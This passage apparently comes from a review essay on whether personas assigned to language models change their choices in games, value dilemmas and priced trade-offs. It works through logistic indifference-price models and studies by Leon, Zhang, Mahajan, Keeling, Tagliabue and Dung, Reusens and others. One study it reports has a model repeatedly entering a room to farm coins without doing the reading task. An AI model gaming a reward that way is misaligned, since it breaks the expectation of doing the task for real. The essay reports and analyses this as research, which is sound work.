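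Stealing always earns more points within a round, by 2 against a partner who splits and by 1 against a partner who steals, so a player who splits gives up points in that round. Over 15 rounds, however, a selfish player may also split, because stealing could provoke the partner into stealing for the rest of the game.

Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds. Personas based on trust and altruism, and those based on duty and reliability, split most consistently. Personas that Leon and colleagues labelled "Analytical" exploited their partner most often. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split throughout most of their games, so most of the difference between personas must come from the two Gemma models. The persona appears to matter only when the model doesn't already strongly tend to cooperate.

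There is little evidence for particular traits. The Analytical group contains only two personas, a detached woman who analyses everything first and a young man who loves risk, and neither description is mainly about exploiting people. Because the virtual human had no fixed strategy, some personas may have faced a more cooperative partner than others. Ministral often revealed its decision at the end of its message, so the partner could respond to it before choosing.

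Some backstories also come close to being instructions for how to play. One character refuses to take advantage of anyone even if he loses by it, and another does whatever benefits him most, without remorse. A model can choose whether to split or steal simply by following these descriptions. The resulting change in behaviour is more than Han and colleagues found, but following the wording explains it at least as well as a trait does.

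Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, analysed a similar game with human partners. Forty-two people at a Chinese university played six rounds with each of five GPT-4o agents, and could talk to the agent before each decision. Each agent was prompted to be extremely high in one of the Big Five traits, to maximise its score, and to show the trait in both its dialogue and its decisions without naming it. Experts who didn't know each agent's assigned trait rated how strongly the agent showed it. All five agents scored between 4.53 and 4.80 out of 5.

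Their cooperation rates were much further apart:

| Agent's dominant trait | Rounds in which the agent cooperated |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 89.3% |
| Conscientiousness | 81.3% |
| Openness | 78.2% |
| Extraversion | 72.2% |
| Neuroticism | 67.5% |

The experts' ratings differ by at most 0.27 of a point, while the cooperation rates differ by almost 22 percentage points. Since each rating concerns a different trait, a higher rating wouldn't necessarily go with more cooperation. Still, the comparison shows that five personas can be almost equally convincing and make quite different choices. The ratings confirm that the prompts worked, but they can't be used to predict how often an agent will cooperate.

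The order of the agents is plausible, with the agreeable one cooperating most. The experiment had no GPT-4o agent without a persona, so it is harder to tell how much the agreeable persona contributed. GPT-4o may cooperate in nearly 90% of rounds without a persona, and the other personas may reduce that rate. This would resemble the dictator game, where most of the difference between personas came from the selfish one.

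The agents' human partners also behaved differently, cooperating in 72.2% of rounds with the agreeable agent and 56.0% with the extraverted one. An agent may have cooperated more because its partners did, or the partners may have been responding to the agent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts changed the agents' language and decisions together, and recommend varying the two separately.

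Players gave up little by cooperating in this game. Two cooperators earned 2 points each, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 3, so cooperating with a cooperative partner meant giving up 1 point. Against a partner who defected, a player earned nothing either way. The instruction to show the trait in decisions is another difficulty, because it makes cooperating part of the agreeable agent's assignment.

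### When models take words at face value

Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in the human players and whether language models could predict their choices. Their results are a warning for anyone who uses a model to judge a trait from a transcript. When players announced a decision, 96% of the time they said they would cooperate, but they defected after 27.6% of those announcements.

Eight open models predicted each player's choice, first from the earlier decisions in the game alone and then with the conversation from the current round added. In rounds where a player had announced a decision, adding the conversation barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 73% to 74%. But the models had mostly started predicting that players would do what they said, so accuracy rose from 76% to 95% when players kept their word and fell from 65% to 17% when they broke it.

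Giving the models a record of what each player had said and then done in earlier rounds corrected much of this. In rounds where players announced a decision they hadn't yet made in that game, the models expected them to follow through 69% of the time when given the conversation without the record. Adding the record lowered the estimate to 40%, which matched how often players followed through. An LLM judge scoring a persona may also give too much weight to friendly promises, although the study tested predictions about people, not ratings of other models. It would be safer to score the decisions directly, or at least to show the judge each statement next to the action that followed.

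### How the permitted answers change the gap

Other studies compare the values a model endorses in general with the ones it favours in concrete situations. Researchers call these stated and revealed preferences, terms borrowed from economics. Most of this work involves no persona, but it has the same problem of turning two sets of answers into one measure of mismatch. The measured mismatch depends heavily on which answers the model is allowed to give.

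Gu and colleagues compared how often a model endorsed a general principle, across ten wordings of a question, with how often it chose the option that fits that principle in concrete cases. The average difference was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it because it gave a neutral answer to 84% of the general questions on average, even when told to choose between two options.

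Some of the measured difference may come from a mismatch between the questions rather than a gap between preference and choice. One general question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner. The model then plays a character called Peter or Kate and picks between two possible partners. Answering yes to the general question is a claim about people in general, so Kate can choose the richer man without contradicting it.

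In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of the answer format on 24 models. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values should take priority, for every pair of 16 values such as truthfulness, privacy and care. To measure revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions. Other researchers had already labelled each action with the values it served. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values, and a rating system like the one used in chess turned the wins and losses into a ranking. They compared the stated and revealed rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

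When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its answers and its choices was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions but still had to choose an action in the dilemmas, the correlation was about 0.7. It rose for many other models too. When neutral answers were allowed in both parts, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

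The first change probably comes from removing arbitrary answers. Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness before creativity but has no consistent preference between privacy and respect. If it has to choose between the latter two, its answer may depend on the wording, and that answer will affect the ranking just as much as the consistent one. With a neutral option, the model can decline to choose, and Mahajan and colleagues leave neutral answers out of the ranking. The fall in the last condition also comes from leaving out neutral answers. Some models gave them to nearly all of the dilemmas, so the revealed ranking was based on the few that remained, and a ρ near zero in that condition doesn't show that a model acts against its stated values.

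The 0.7 figure for Llama covers only the comparisons in which the model took a side, and neither it nor the 0.2 figure is the true one. Mahajan and colleagues interpret neutral answers as a sign that a model's preferences are weak or depend on context. Gu and colleagues suspect that training made Claude avoid committing itself, because it did take sides in concrete scenarios. If Gu and colleagues are right, leaving out neutral answers may remove priorities that a model acts on but doesn't state.

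Tests of personas have the same problem. In Andric's pilot study on altruism, every model chose the balanced option whenever there was one, which would have made a generous persona and a selfish one look identical. But removing the balanced option forces a model with no real preference to express one. Reporting how often models choose the neutral answer and repeating each forced choice with the options reversed would both help. Zhang and colleagues ran their predictors with the options in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the letter A or B.

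Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system prompt. It listed the 16 values in the order the model had given and told the model to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. A few small models became more consistent, but many became less so, including all the Claude models tested. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of steering improved alignment by about 23% with three values and by only about 4% with six.

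These models may still have the values in question. To follow the prompt, a model has to work out which of the 16 values each action serves and reach the same answer as the researchers. Even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might not reproduce the ranking in its prompt, because the scoring gives a win to every value behind the chosen action, including low-ranked ones that happened to be on the same side.

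### Where the gap appears

The table brings together the experiments that gave a model a persona or a set of values and then measured a choice.

| Study | Persona or instruction | Choice | Did the choice follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Agreeable, from trait keywords | Siding with the user on a moral dilemma | Mostly no, with a small effect under some wordings |
| Han and colleagues | Self-regulated, from trait keywords | How many cards to turn over | No |
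| Kocielnik and colleagues | 30 varied characters | Sycophancy and the card game, in a separate session | Little or no link with self-reports |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | 30 varied characters | Confidence ratings, in a separate session | Partly, but less than without personas |
| Mahajan and colleagues | The model's own ranking of 16 values | Dilemmas with two actions | Unreliably |
| Leon and colleagues | Backstories | Split or steal | Yes in some models, hardly in others |
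| Zhang and colleagues | One extreme trait, to be shown in decisions | Cooperate or defect | Yes, though with no baseline |

The gap is most visible when the persona consists of adjectives or background details that are only indirectly related to the task. For example, "agreeable" doesn't settle what to do about a moral dilemma. Choices change more when the prompt describes conduct that matches one of the options, such as when a character who refuses to exploit anyone has to choose between splitting and stealing. Personascope showed the same pattern. Telling GPT-4.1 to answer as Voldemort changed its answers far more than giving it the name alone.

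The agreeable persona had little effect in the sycophancy task, where agreeing with the user carried no penalty, but cooperation varied with the persona in both games, where it meant giving up points, so the penalty doesn't explain the pattern. However, the prompts in the games came closest to prescribing the choice, so the games' results could reflect a trait, obedience to the prompt, or both. Because both games kept their payoffs fixed, they also can't show how many points the agreeable agent would give up before it stopped cooperating.

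## Trade-offs that put a price on acting in character

In the search task, a model that hands over searches it doesn't need gives only weak evidence of generosity, because any model willing to play the part will do it. Deducting points for handing them over helps, but testing only one penalty can miss the persona's effect. If the model accepts a 5-point penalty both with and without the persona, the penalty may have been too small for the persona to matter, and if it refuses both times, the penalty may have been too large. To find out how much difference a persona makes, a researcher has to offer the same choice at a range of penalties and see where the model stops acting in character.

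### From a single choice to a price

In a simple priced version of the search task, the model earns points for its own assignment, and handing over a block of searches lowers its score by a stated number of points. The researcher tries several costs, from nothing up to more than the model is likely to pay, and repeats each one many times with the persona and without it. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The result is a share of trait-consistent choices at each cost, and a logistic regression can turn those shares into a price:

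logit P = a + bT − kc

- **P** is the probability that the model picks the trait-consistent option, here handing over the searches. Its logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is 0 when P is 50%, positive above that and negative below.
- **c** is the cost of that option, in points.
- **T** is 1 when the persona is present and 0 when it is absent.
- **a** is how strongly the model leans towards the option when it is free and there is no persona.
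- **b** is what the persona adds to that lean.
- **k** is how much each point of cost takes away from it.

At the indifference price the model picks the option half the time, so the logit is 0. Setting a + bT − kc to 0 and solving for c gives

c = (a + bT) / k

The model will give up a/k points without the persona and (a + b)/k points with it. The difference, b/k, is the persona's effect in points.

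For example, let a = 3, b = 1.2 and k = 0.3. The indifference price is 3/0.3 = 10 points without the persona and 4.2/0.3 = 14 with it, so the persona is worth 4 points. The formula also gives the share of generous choices at each cost:

| Cost in points | Without the persona | With the persona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 85.8% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 64.6% | 85.8% |
| 12 | 35.4% | 64.6% |
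| 16 | 14.2% | 35.4% |
| 20 | 4.7% | 14.2% |

The persona makes generous choices only about 3 percentage points more frequent when they don't require giving up any points, because the model is already generous almost every time. When being generous means giving up 12 points, the same persona adds 29 percentage points. Someone who tested only the first case would conclude that the persona has little effect.

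The ratio b/k is also easier to compare between models than b alone. A model that chooses more erratically will have smaller values of a, b and k, since its choices respond less to everything, but dividing by k cancels this effect. However, the ratio doesn't distinguish a trait from obedience to the prompt, and a shift of 4 points means little if points don't matter to the model.

### A persona whose effect fades

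The formula so far assumes that the persona adds the same amount to the logit at every cost. A persona that consists mostly of warm words might instead make a difference only while generosity is cheap. An interaction term allows for this:

logit P = a + bT − kc − dTc

Here d is the extra amount each point of cost takes away when the persona is present. The persona now adds b − dc, which falls as the cost rises and reaches 0 at a cost of b/d. The indifference price becomes (a + b)/(k + d) with the persona and is still a/k without it.

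In the example, a d of 0.05 reduces the number of points the model with the persona gives up before it becomes indifferent from 14 to 12, which halves the persona's effect. With a d of 0.12, it becomes indifferent at 4.2/0.42 = 10 points, the same as without the persona. It is still a little more generous when it has few points to give up. At 4 points, it makes the generous choice 93% of the time, compared with 86% without the persona.

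In that last case the persona may not have affected generosity at all. The logit with the persona is 4.2 − 0.42c, which is exactly 1.4 times the logit without it. A persona that only made the model's choices less random would produce the same result, with more generous choices below 10 points and fewer above. A researcher who tested only low costs would mistake this for generosity, so testing costs on both sides of the indifference price is worthwhile. Applying the formula beyond the costs tested is also unwise, because a straight-line interaction always predicts that the persona's effect will eventually reverse.

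### Points against pain and pleasure

Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) provide an early example of the method in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* To explore how one might test whether language models can feel anything, they adapted an approach from animal research, in which scientists observe, for instance, how much cold an animal will tolerate to reach better food. They did not assign the models a persona.

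In their game, the model picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, which it was instructed to maximise. In one experiment, the researchers told the model in the prompt that picking 3 would also bring momentary pain. In the other, they told it that picking 2 would bring pleasure. They varied the stated intensity, using either numbers from 1 to 10 or eight descriptions from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain or "exhilarating" for pleasure. They ran each version 50 times on nine models. In a control version with no pain or pleasure, all nine picked 3 every time.

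The model always had to give up 1 point to avoid the pain, but the intensity of the pain varied. Keeling and colleagues calculated the intensity at which the probability of picking 3 fell to 50%. Their formula for this switch point, −β0/β1, has the same form as a/k, where β0 is the starting lean and β1 is the effect of each step in intensity.

On the numbered pain scale, the models behaved very differently:

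| Model | Response as the stated pain increased |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Command R+ | Switched from maximising points to avoiding pain at a threshold |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Picked 3 less often, but without a clear switch |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Picked 3 only slightly less often |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain even at level 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Avoided pain to the same extent at every level |

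Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the sharpest threshold. Each extra level of pain cut its odds of picking 3 by 94%, so it would go from picking 3 in 90% of runs to 10% within about two levels. GPT-4o mini also responded clearly to pain intensity, but its switch point was below the lowest level tested. A penalty can therefore have a statistically significant effect on a model's choices even if the experiment doesn't find the level at which the model switches.

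For pleasure, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched away from maximising points on both scales, and GPT-4o mini did so on the verbal one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 almost always took the points, however intense the pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training made some models avoid any mention of pain, while training for helpfulness made some stick to the user's goal of maximising points. If so, a model that always makes the same choice may be following a rule that overrides the trade-off and could hide a graded response.

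The verbal scales caused further problems. Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating", apparently because it didn't treat "excruciating" as the stronger word. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of runs with "extremely intense" pain, and the analysis counted those refusals as choices against maximising points. A persona experiment should record refusals separately, since a model that refuses hasn't made the trade-off. It should also use numbers rather than adjectives to describe what the model would give up.

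Option 2 gave more points than option 1 and was at least as good in every other respect, so picking 1 was never sensible. Llama 3.1 8B often picked 1 anyway, although it had passed the control version, so the added pain or pleasure may have made the game too complicated. Including an option that is never worth picking is a useful check on whether a model understands the task.

All nine models are now old, and which of them switched is no guide to how current models would behave.

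### Rooms with an entry fee

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) applied the idea of trade-offs to an agent task. They compared the choices of three somewhat newer models, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the models' stated preferences. They first asked each model three open questions, such as what it would most like to talk about or work on, and repeated each question 100 times. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 often named consciousness and understanding, while Sonnet 3.7's answers were more varied and included AI, creativity and language.

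They then put each model in a virtual environment with four rooms, each containing 20 letters from users. One room had letters about the topics the model had named. The others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour of all four, the model could move around, read letters and reply to them. There were three conditions, with ten sessions per model in each:

- **Free exploration:** The model could enter any room at no cost.
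- **Cost:** After it had read four letters, the model received 200 coins and had to pay to enter rooms. The preferred room cost 20 coins, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the criticism room 2.
- **Reward:** After four letters, entering a room earned coins. The preferred room paid 2, the coding and repetitive rooms 10 each, and the criticism room 20.

The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its preferred room. A model with no preference would read about 25% there.

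| Model | Free exploration | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the rooms were free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 favoured the topics they had said they liked, and Sonnet 3.7 did not. Opus 4 mostly kept its preference when coins were involved, although individual sessions in the reward condition ranged from 7% to 58%. Sonnet 4 had the strongest preference when exploring freely but lost nearly all of it once coins were introduced, so its behaviour with free rooms would have been a poor guide to its behaviour with coins.

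Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25% share suggests a strong preference, because the preferred room cost ten times as much as the criticism room, or paid a tenth as much. But the models read their first four letters before the coins were introduced, and usually began in the preferred room. Sonnet 4 read an average of fewer than 14 letters per session in the cost condition, so those early letters could account for much of its share.

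The coins may not have been much of a cost either. They could only be used to pay for entry, and Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend them. Nearly all the recorded sessions in the cost condition ended with more than 120 of the 200 coins unspent. Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out when it had plenty left, and Sonnet 4 didn't seem to realise that one entry fee allowed it to read several letters. When a model misunderstands a price, its choices reflect its ability as well as its preferences.

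In the reward condition, models could earn coins by entering a room without reading anything. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the criticism room, collecting an average of 1,150 coins per ten-minute session while reading about six letters there. Tagliabue and Dung recommend tying costs and rewards to a single behaviour in future, which here could mean charging for each letter. Finding an indifference price would also require several fee levels, since each condition used only one set of fees.

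### When the model never switches

A price estimate is impossible if a model makes the same choice at every cost. This happened in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), where models booked hotel rooms for a user. Each model made 240 choices between two rooms that could differ in view, floor, access to the hotel club, minibar, smartphone, cancellation terms and price, which ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night.

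The researchers fitted a logit model with a coefficient for every feature, then divided each feature's coefficient by the size of the price coefficient to estimate the language model's willingness to pay for that feature. This is the same calculation as b/k, with a hotel feature in place of the persona. When the language models were given no information about the user, the estimated extra payment for club access was HK$849 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, HK$1,349 for GPT-4o and HK$1,874 for Llama 3.3 70B. In an earlier study of human guests, it was HK$437.

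Reusens and colleagues then added a persona for the user, not the model. When the user was a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the cheapest room every time. Any sufficiently large weight on price predicts all of those choices correctly, and a larger weight always fits slightly better, so the regression has no best estimate. GPT-4o and Llama also picked the cheapest room more than 95% of the time. Their few exceptions made an estimate possible, but it included a negative price for a better view, which is hard to interpret.

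There are at least two explanations for Gemini's behaviour. It may have paid extra for comfort if the difference had been smaller. Prices rose in steps of HK$400, so the results don't show whether it would have paid an extra HK$20 for a refundable booking. Or it may have treated the description as a rule to minimise the price. The second explanation seems likely, since "as budget-friendly as possible" is close to an instruction, but testing it would require much smaller price differences. Without that test, researchers can report only an upper limit on how much extra Gemini would pay.

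A character described as "always generous, whatever the cost" would cause the same problem in the search task. If the model handed over the searches at every cost up to 20 points, its indifference price would be above 20, and the persona's effect would be unknown. The researcher could raise the costs or describe the character so as to allow a trade-off. If the model still never switched, it would be better described as following a rule than as having a price.

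A clean switch is much less of a problem. On the verbal pain scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its choice so abruptly that Keeling and colleagues couldn't fit a meaningful regression either, but its switch point clearly lay between two neighbouring levels. At temperature 0, a model gives essentially the same answer every time, so even a slight preference looks absolute when a researcher repeats one question. Reusens and colleagues used temperature 0 but varied the rooms, which gave them differences to analyse.

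The other user was on a business trip, with the company paying for everything. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562, almost 29 times the price of the most expensive room. No two rooms differed by more than HK$1,600, so Gemini never chose to pay a difference anywhere near that large. The estimate is so high because it is calculated by dividing by the price coefficient, which was close to 0 once the persona had made price nearly irrelevant. A persona can therefore change the indifference price by making the model give less weight to the cost (a smaller k) as well as by making it give more weight to the trait.

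Offering intermediate answers can also make all-or-nothing choices less likely. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked models what someone would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and gave them eight possible replies. It used their choices to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. Prompts to prioritise one of these goals shifted the weights in the expected direction, but by more than the same goals shift them in people. Gemini's response to the student may be an extreme case of the same tendency. However, the task had no stated cost that could be raised, so the weights can't be converted into a price.

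### Checking that the choices fit together

An indifference price makes sense only if the model has a reasonably stable ranking of the options. Suppose it prefers handing over 10 searches to handing over 20, and 20 to 30, but prefers 30 to 10. These choices form a cycle, and no set of values for the three options could explain them.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested for such cycles in 12 models without personas. Each question offered two investment portfolios, A and B, that differed in expected return and risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the model made its choice with the next token (the unit of text it produces at each step). The model therefore gave no explanation that could sway a judge, but it also had no opportunity to reason, so the results may not carry over to models that think before they act.

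For the seven open models, the researchers could measure preferences without sampling answers. A model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, before it picks one, and the difference between the scores for A and B shows how strongly it leans towards one of them. For the five closed models, the researchers mostly estimated this lean from repeated choices. Direct access to the scores could help with a model that always picks the generous option, whatever the cost. If its lean towards that option weakens as the cost rises, the trend gives some idea of where it might switch.

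Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio at μ − βR, where μ is the expected return and R is the square of that return plus the square of the standard deviation, which measures the risk. They calculated β by dividing the effect of R on the model's choices by the effect of the return, so β is the amount of return the model will give up to avoid one unit of R. It was positive for all 12 models, so all were averse to risk, but it varied nearly fourfold. For example, if the standard deviation of a portfolio with a 5% return rose from 10% to 20%, Qwen3-8B would need about 1 percentage point of extra return by this formula to value it equally, and Ministral 3 8B would need about 4.

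To look for cycles in the models' preferences, the researchers took sets of three portfolios, offered them in pairs, and checked whether the third choice agreed with the ranking implied by the other two. Four models were consistent every time, and seven others in at least 95% of cases. The lowest score was 86%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a score left out of the paper's summary of the range. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, every model preferred it. These results are encouraging for measuring the trade-offs models make, at least in simple choices between two numbers.

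The models did much worse when the two portfolios were identical. They should then have picked A and B equally often, but most of them strongly favoured one label, usually the first. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but near an indifference price the options are almost equally attractive, so the label can determine the choice. If the generous option in the search task is always A and the model favours A by 0.6 on the logit scale, then with a k of 0.3 the estimated indifference price will be 2 points too high. Buchanan and Foster removed this bias by repeating every question with the labels swapped and averaging the results. Reusens and colleagues left several smaller models out of the hotel study's main results because they preferred the first room too strongly or chose too erratically.

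Other irrelevant changes also affected the results. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. In the hotel study, a shorter description of the club roughly halved what the models would pay for it. A longer description of the harbour view nearly doubled Gemini's price for it and more than quadrupled the other two models' prices. A single price therefore depends partly on how the researcher presented the choice. The persona's effect, b/k, is safer because it compares two prices for the same choice, provided the options and their descriptions are identical with and without the persona.

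Buchanan and Foster also showed that training can set the trade-offs a model makes. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose portfolios as an investor with a particular attitude to risk would, and its choices afterwards closely matched the target. This is a more direct way to give a model a cautious persona than training it on cautious-sounding text, though the test covered only portfolio choices.

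## What counts as a stake for a language model

A stake is the consequence attached to a choice, and it can be either stated in the prompt or actually carried out. An indifference price of 14 points is evidence of generosity only if losing points makes a difference to the model. In most of the experiments so far, the points are numbers in a prompt that nobody redeems and the model can't spend. Researchers who study people face the same problem when they ask participants to imagine money instead of paying them, and they can check how much the payment matters.

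### What real money changes for people

In a prisoner's dilemma, such as split or steal, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Loennqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2010), in *It pays to pay*, had 60 people play one for money and another 60 play a hypothetical version. Those playing for money were less generous. Personality predicted choices only in the paid game, where people low in neuroticism and high in openness transferred more to their partner. If models behaved similarly, a test with imaginary payoffs could miss a persona's effect on choices.

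The groups were small, however. With 60 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant, so a trait's correlation could reach that threshold in one group and narrowly miss it in the other even if money made little difference.

Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026), in *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, had 259 students play both versions. In an online survey, the students said how they would respond if an imaginary partner cooperated and if the partner defected. At least a week later, they faced the same two decisions in a laboratory for real money. Most were conditional cooperators, who cooperate only with a partner who cooperates.

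| Type | Hypothetical game | Paid game |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | 82.6% | 78.0% |
| Free rider (always defects) | 7.7% | 18.5% |
| Full cooperator (always cooperates) | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| Other | 1.6% | 1.2% |

In Fallucchi and colleagues' study, students' hypothetical play in a survey only modestly predicted their play for money, although it was the best predictor available and the paper calls it a strong one. The two games classified 72% of students as the same type, but about 66% would have matched by chance because conditional cooperators were so common in both. Among students who were conditional cooperators in the survey, 82% were also conditional cooperators for money, compared with 58% of the rest. The correlation was 0.22.

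None of the Big Five traits predicted conditional cooperation in the paid game. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but that study measured how much people transferred, not how they responded to a partner's choice. The students' personality questionnaire also had only two items per trait.

Both studies found that people were less generous when the money was real. Some of the change among the students may have come from the different amounts and wording in the two games, but we would expect a change in this direction if being generous with imaginary money is easier. Hypothetical choices can therefore give some information about real ones and still overstate generosity. We can't assume that either result applies to models, because it isn't obvious what their equivalent of real money would be.

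### Four kinds of stake

For a model, a stake could be points named in the prompt, a loss on the task it was given, an outcome carried out in some environment, or a change to the model itself or its resources. The search task could use any of them.

The easiest version of a stake is to tell the model that it loses 1 point for each search it gives away. If the prompt also instructs it to maximise points, the model has two conflicting instructions, one to be generous and one to score highly. Keeling and colleagues' game worked this way. But the points need not matter to the model beyond that instruction. If it gives up 14 points, we learn how it weighs one part of the prompt against another.

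A model that gives away searches it needs ends up with gaps in its report, so it does worse on its assigned task even without a stated penalty. Companies train models to complete tasks, so generosity usually competes with the model's tendency to finish its own task. A researcher can check for that tendency by testing whether the model avoids wasting searches when it has no persona. It is still uncertain whether the model foresees the loss, and whether it treats helping the other agent as part of its assignment.

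When an outcome is carried out, software changes something after the model chooses, such as lowering a balance, deleting a file or sending an email. If the task continues, the model has to work with the result. The environment can be a simulation, as long as the change affects what happens later. An outcome can be real without being a loss. Tagliabue and Dung's models, for example, paid coins that they had no other use for. The model may also infer that a simulated account probably holds no money, or fail to detect that the balance has changed.

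The last possible stake is a change to the model or its resources, such as less computing power, retraining, or steering of its activations. The operator could really make such a change, and it might affect everything the model does afterwards. But it would often come after the conversation has ended, when the model can't observe it or connect it to its choice. It is also unclear which changes a model would treat as losses. More computing power would help with future tasks, but a model trained not to seek resources might choose less of it.

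These stakes can overlap. If a prompt offers computing power in exchange for points but nobody supplies the computing power, the model is still choosing between descriptions. Two large experiments from 2026 show how much such descriptions can affect choices.

### The same game in different units

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether the size of the payoffs alone affects cooperation. They are a different team from the one behind *The Personality Illusion*. Five commercial models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against a copy of themselves. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, told each player to keep its total penalty as low as possible, and gave it one of two personas with the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

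Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, that player received 0 and the other received 10. Han, Huynh and colleagues multiplied all four penalties by a factor, λ, which took ten values from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and ran 10,000 games in total.

Changing λ shouldn't affect a player who cares only about penalties. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p. The expected penalties in one round are:

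- **Cooperate:** λ[2p + 10(1 − p)]
- **Defect:** λ[0p + 6(1 − p)]

Cooperating therefore adds λ(4 − 2p) to the player's expected penalty. This is always positive, so defecting is better in a single round whatever the size of the penalties. Over ten rounds, a player may gain by cooperating early if that keeps the partner cooperative. But λ multiplies every plan's total penalty, so the same plan is best at every scale.

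Yet the cooperation rate of all five models varied with scale by more than chance would explain. In the table, the persona effect is the cooperation rate with the cooperative persona minus the rate with the selfish one, in percentage points. Only the two smallest scales have no penalty above 1 in the prompt.

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate | Persona effect at the two smallest scales | Persona effect at the other eight |
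|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok's cooperation rate changed the most, but not steadily. It cooperated in 27% of rounds at the smallest scale, 91% when λ was 2, 65% when λ was 100 and 87% at the largest scale. Claude and Qwen changed much less. The models often moved in opposite directions, so the average across all five varied by only 15 percentage points, although three of the models each varied by more than that.

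English prompts produced the largest changes in four of the five models. Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons between scales, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts listed penalties but told players to maximise their reward.

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more with the selfish persona than with the cooperative one. At larger scales, the effect reversed for Claude and Gemini and nearly disappeared for GPT, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told to be selfish.

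One possible reason is that "cooperative" is ambiguous in a story about an interrogation. It could mean staying loyal to the other suspect, which counts as cooperation in the game, or helping the police by betraying them. Han, Huynh and colleagues think this is the most likely explanation for Qwen and Grok, though they didn't test it. It doesn't explain why Claude and Gemini changed direction, unless the size of the numbers also affected how they read the word.

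A stable cooperative trait wouldn't explain the change either. If the cooperative persona made cooperating worth a fixed amount to the model, say 5 penalty points, its effect might shrink as the penalties grow, but it shouldn't be negative when they are smallest. With λ at 0.01, cooperating adds at most 0.04 points to the expected penalty in a single round, which the 5 points should easily outweigh. With λ at 1,000, it adds at least 2,000 points, so the persona should make almost no difference. Han, Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may process small decimals differently, but their experiment can't separate this from the other explanations they offer.

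A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the persona in both ranges, with effects of +57.7 and +68.0 points. The paper reports this result only in an appendix because Google had labelled the model a preview, which meant others might not be able to use it later. The reversal is therefore common in this experiment but not universal. Every game included a persona, so we can't tell whether the cooperative persona, the selfish one or both changed the models' choices.

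A trait score taken at one scale can therefore have the wrong sign. A researcher who tested Claude with penalties of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 would conclude that the cooperative persona made it less cooperative, and one who used 20, 60 and 100 would conclude the opposite. Points have no natural unit, so neither researcher has a good reason to prefer their own numbers. Repeating the test at several scales and reporting each result separately would be safer, since an average could hide the reversal.

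### Gambles for tokens, computing power and steering

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to risk in models without an assigned persona, varying both the size of the numbers and what they stood for. Their method can show how a stated stake affects a choice without the added effect of a persona.

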